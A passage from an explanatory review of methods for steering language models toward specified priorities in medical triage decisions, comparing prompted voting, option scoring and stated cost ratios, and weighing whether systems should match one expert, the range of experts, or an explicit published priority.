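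Each model answered every scenario five times with the high prompt and five times with the low one, at a temperature of 0.7. When the target was the high end, every answer given with the high prompt counted as a vote for that option, and every answer given with the low prompt counted as a vote against it. The score of option *x* is therefore

$$S(x) = n_{\text{high}}(x) - n_{\text{low}}(x)$$

In one scenario, six casualties arrive at a field hospital, and the medic has only an inexperienced colleague to help. The medic can treat three patients well and leave three to the colleague, or the two can treat all six together. Hu and colleagues label splitting the patients as high risk aversion. Here is an invented vote count for that target.

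| Option | Votes for (high prompt) | Votes against (low prompt) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the patients | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Treat all six together | 3 | 5 | −2 |

With the high prompt alone, treating all six together would win by 3 votes to 2. Votes cast when the model is told to take risks count against an option, and they reverse this result because the model prefers treating all six together even more strongly under that instruction. The method chooses the option whose support increases most under the high prompt, which cancels out the model's default preference.

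The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes, with the high target first and the low target second.

| Model | Unsteered | One prompted answer | Votes for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6% / 39.4% | 58.3% / 38.6% | 46.5% / 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5% / 45.5% | 73.0% / 64.2% | 80.5% / 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9% / 45.1% | 68.9% / 54.8% | 75.0% / 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% / 50.6% | 79.6% / 76.1% | 83.0% / 86.4% |

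Most of the improvement came from the votes against. With five votes for and none against, Llama 2 13B's accuracy was 79.5% and 75.8%, no better than with a single answer.

The method also makes the two directions look more equal than they are. If a scenario has two options, reversing the target reverses every vote, so a model that is right for one target will usually be right for the other. Suppose a model splits the patients in all five runs with the high prompt and in four of five with the low one. Voting would then select splitting them for the high target and treating all six together for the low target, even though the low prompt hardly changed the model's choices. Because voting can produce good decisions from a weak prompt, it is a poor way to measure steerability or asymmetry.

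#### Which attributes were hardest?

Hu and colleagues found that protocol focus was the easiest attribute to steer, though the evidence is weak because it comes from only three scenarios. In the main text they list utilitarianism and risk aversion as harder to steer, but in an appendix they say fairness is the hardest.

Part of the difficulty with risk aversion may lie in the labels and prompts. Suppose that in the field hospital, treating everyone together gives each of six patients a 50% chance of survival, while splitting them gives three patients a 90% chance and the other three 10%. Both options save three people on average. If the patients' outcomes are independent, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of 1.2 when they are treated together and 0.7 when they are split, so splitting is indeed less risky by that measure. But a medic who worries most about the worst-off patient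 could reasonably call it more dangerous. Under the low prompt, the model should seek "a superior expected outcome, even if the total expected value is lower", which is also unclear.

The two prompts for an attribute are also not always opposites. The low fairness prompt tells the model to let its reasoning reflect its prejudices, while the low moral desert prompt merely tells it to ignore merit and consider things such as medical urgency. Many people would regard ignoring merit as neutral rather than as the opposite extreme.

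### Scoring options instead of choosing one

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing steering methods on these scenarios. The user selects a scenario, a model and a target, such as high moral desert. The software adds the matching prompt, has the model give its reasoning before its answer, and displays two versions side by side. In one example, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Mistral 7B chose to treat the thief first without steering, but with the high moral desert prompt it chose the other person because of their "moral merit".

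Their results give a clearer breakdown by attribute. They come from newer models from 2024, with a single prompted answer and no voting. Each scenario counts twice, once for each end of the attribute.

| Attribute | Decisions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | 6 | 83.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Fairness | 12 | 75.0% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
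| Risk aversion | 16 | 56.3% | 50.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Continuing care | 24 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Moral desert | 24 | 83.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Utilitarianism | 42 | 64.3% | 69.0% | 64.3% | 73.8% |
| Average | | 75.0% | 65.7% | 75.3% | 74.1% |

The unsteered models scored 50% on almost every attribute. These scores are not evidence of the models' values, because a model that gives the same answer every time is right for one end of an attribute and wrong for the other. A single decision changes the score by 17 points on protocol focus and about 2 on utilitarianism, so the differences between models on attributes with few decisions could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues had suggested that larger models are easier to steer, but here the 70-billion-parameter model did no better on average than the 7-billion one.

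Kaleido, a model trained to judge whether an action supports or opposes a value, had the highest average, 82.6%. It rated the options instead of choosing between them.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, developed this idea for ordinary language models. The model scores every option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, considering all the options together. The prompt includes five similar cases that have already been scored, chosen so that they cover every possible score. A simple calculation then picks the option closest to the target:

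$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \sqrt{\sum_a (s_{x,a} - t_a)^2}$$

Here *s*<sub>x,a</sub> is the score of option *x* on attribute *a*, and *t*<sub>a</sub> is the target for that attribute. Suppose a medic's profile is 0.2 for moral desert and 0.8 for risk aversion. If option A scores 0.9 and 0.7 on these attributes and option B scores 0.3 and 0.5, their distances from the target are 0.71 and 0.32, so the program picks B. The program can reuse the same scores for a medic with a different profile without querying the model again.

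Kitware used this method in the first phase of In the Moment, but Adams and colleagues tested it on moral questions from an online forum and on ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage. With Llama 3.3 70B, it chose the right chatbot answer 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% when the prompt only described the target. Guessing would score 50%. On the moral questions, the method scored 58.9%, compared with 54.8% for the prompt that only described the target. Kaleido, which had done so well on triage, barely beat guessing on either task.

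In separate tests on two smaller models, the examples themselves raised the scoring method's accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.9 points. Adding solved cases to the prompt that described the target made no consistent difference.

The distance formula also treats all attributes as equally important unless someone adds weights. In the moral data, an option that has nothing to do with a value gets a score of 0.5, the same as an option on which the human raters' judgements cancelled out. The formula could therefore match a medic with a moderate profile to an option simply because the option is irrelevant to the value.

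### Steering by a stated cost ratio

A target of 0.8 for risk aversion has no obvious meaning in a hospital. It is easier to discuss how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed emergency cost *R*, and let *p* be the probability that the patient needs emergency care. Sending the patient to the emergency department has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and not sending them has an expected cost of *pR*. Escalating is the better choice when *pR* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

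$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a missed emergency is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%, and if the false alarm is 9 times as bad, it is 90%.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested whether models follow such a ratio. They gave 1,248 written patient cases to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. The model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one conversation, and decided whether the patient should go to the emergency department in another. The steering prompt listed the cost of each error, such as 10 and 1, and told the model to minimise the expected cost. The ratios ran from 1:100 to 100:1.

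One case is a 58-year-old former smoker who has passed red urine once, without pain, and feels fine. Suppose a model gives him a 5% chance of needing emergency care. It should tell him not to go to the emergency department if the ratio is 10:1, because the threshold is then 9%, but to go if the ratio is 100:1, because the threshold is then 1%.

#### Recovering the ratio a model follows

We can use the two sets of answers to work out which ratio the model is following. Suppose it gives four patients probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 60%, and sends only the last two to hospital. Its threshold is between 15% and 30%, so it behaves as if *R* were between 2.3 and 5.7. If the prompt had asked for a ratio of 9 to 1, the model should also have sent the patient at 15%.

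Real decisions are less tidy near the threshold, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the model's decisions. If the curve crosses 50% at a probability of *t*, the recovered ratio is

$$R = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

This is similar to finding lambda for the coin tosses from a fitted curve, but with the probability of an emergency instead of the size of the loss. A rule based on the recovered ratio generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

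| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at every level of reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 with little or no reasoning | Hardly moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 at every level of reasoning | Moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios |

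For example, a model that adjusts too little might respond to 10:1 as if it were 5:1, and to 1:10 as if it were 1:2. The requested ratios differ by a factor of 100, but the model responds as if they differed by a factor of only 10. It would still get a perfect score on a test that checked only the direction of the change. Stating the threshold instead of the costs produced similar results, so difficulty in converting costs to a threshold is probably not the main problem.

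#### When the probabilities are wrong

A model can follow the ratio perfectly and still make bad decisions if its probabilities are wrong, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of needing emergency care, but only 10% of them need it. A hospital that wants a ratio of 9 to 1 should then set the model's threshold at 30%, because a threshold of 10% would send far too many people to emergency care.

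Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the threshold from a sample of cases that local clinicians have reviewed. Ordinary software can then make the decision instead of the model, by comparing the model's probability for each case with the threshold. This works if the model ranks patients well, as the models did here. In the main set of cases, they gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time.

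#### Priority or ability?

The study responded to Ramaswamy and colleagues, who had tested the consumer service ChatGPT Health and found that it caught only 48% of clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues argue that much of this failure came from an unstated priority, not a lack of medical knowledge. When they gave GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind the service, a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly half with no increase in false alarms.

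That last detail partly undermines their explanation. If the service had only given too much weight to avoiding false alarms, catching more emergencies should have produced more false alarms. An improvement without more false alarms suggests that its decisions were also worse than the model's own probabilities allowed, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge such a gap. They could not rerun the service to find the reason.

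The evidence is also limited because each case came in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 clear emergencies represent only four underlying cases. A broader set had 78 underlying cases. It counted 40 as emergencies, including those where doctors were unsure between the emergency department and an appointment within two days. On this set, the ratio prompts raised the share of emergencies caught by roughly 30%, with slightly more false alarms.

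### Whom or what to match

The developer of a triage system could try to match one trusted expert, the spread of experts, or an explicit priority.

Matching one expert makes sense when the system acts for that person, for instance as a back-up for a medic with too many casualties. The medic knows roughly what to expect, and the system's decisions should be consistent because they follow a single profile. The 85% preference for matched systems suggests that medics want this, but it doesn't show that the matched systems treated patients better. A medic who favours soldiers from their own unit would probably trust an AI that does the same, even though the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment.

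Higher trust can even be harmful. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that people already trust AI too much in grave decisions, and that a well-designed system should sometimes reduce their trust. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* says that people deciding whether to delegate to an AI system should weigh how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are open to it, as well as whether it shares their values.

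Comparing the system's decisions with the range of expert decisions avoids having to pick one expert, and it is a good way to catch decisions that no expert would make. It is a weak test when experts disagree widely, because almost any decision will then fall within the range. A system could always side with the strictest tenth of medics and pass every time. If widely used, it would apply that strictness to far more patients than one strict medic would. The developer could instead make the system choose each option as often as the experts do. That would suit a simulation of medics, but in a real emergency it would make a patient's treatment depend on chance.

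People can criticize an explicit priority before anyone is hurt. If a hospital publishes a ratio of 9 to 1, patients and doctors can object to it, and an auditor can check whether the system follows it. A remote clinic and a crowded city hospital can choose different ratios. But someone has to choose the number, and a single ratio treats all missed emergencies as equally bad, whether the patient would have lost a finger or died. The method also needs a probability to compare with the threshold. The crew with the robber in their ambulance have no such probability, because the two patients are equally badly hurt and the disagreement is about what each deserves.

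A target taken from human decisions can include human mistakes. A medic who treats a lightly wounded soldier first may care most about the number of survivors, or may have misjudged the other patient's chances. The decision is the same in both cases, so a system that copies it could turn a mistake into a permanent preference. Cohn and colleagues reduced this problem by giving participants injury estimates, so that everyone decided with the same information. Researchers could also ask experts for their probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues did with models. They could then infer each expert's ratio and apply it to more accurate probabilities, which would keep the expert's priority and remove at least some of the mistakes.

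This would not correct a biased priority. Suppose an expert's decisions imply a ratio of 9 for men and 3 for women with the same symptoms. The expert would then send men to hospital at a probability of 10% but women only at 25%. A system that perfectly matched this expert, or a group of experts with the same bias, would repeat the difference. It therefore seems best to set the ratio for escalation decisions openly and use expert decisions as a check. If the system's decision differs from that of nearly all the experts on a case, someone should find out which was wrong.
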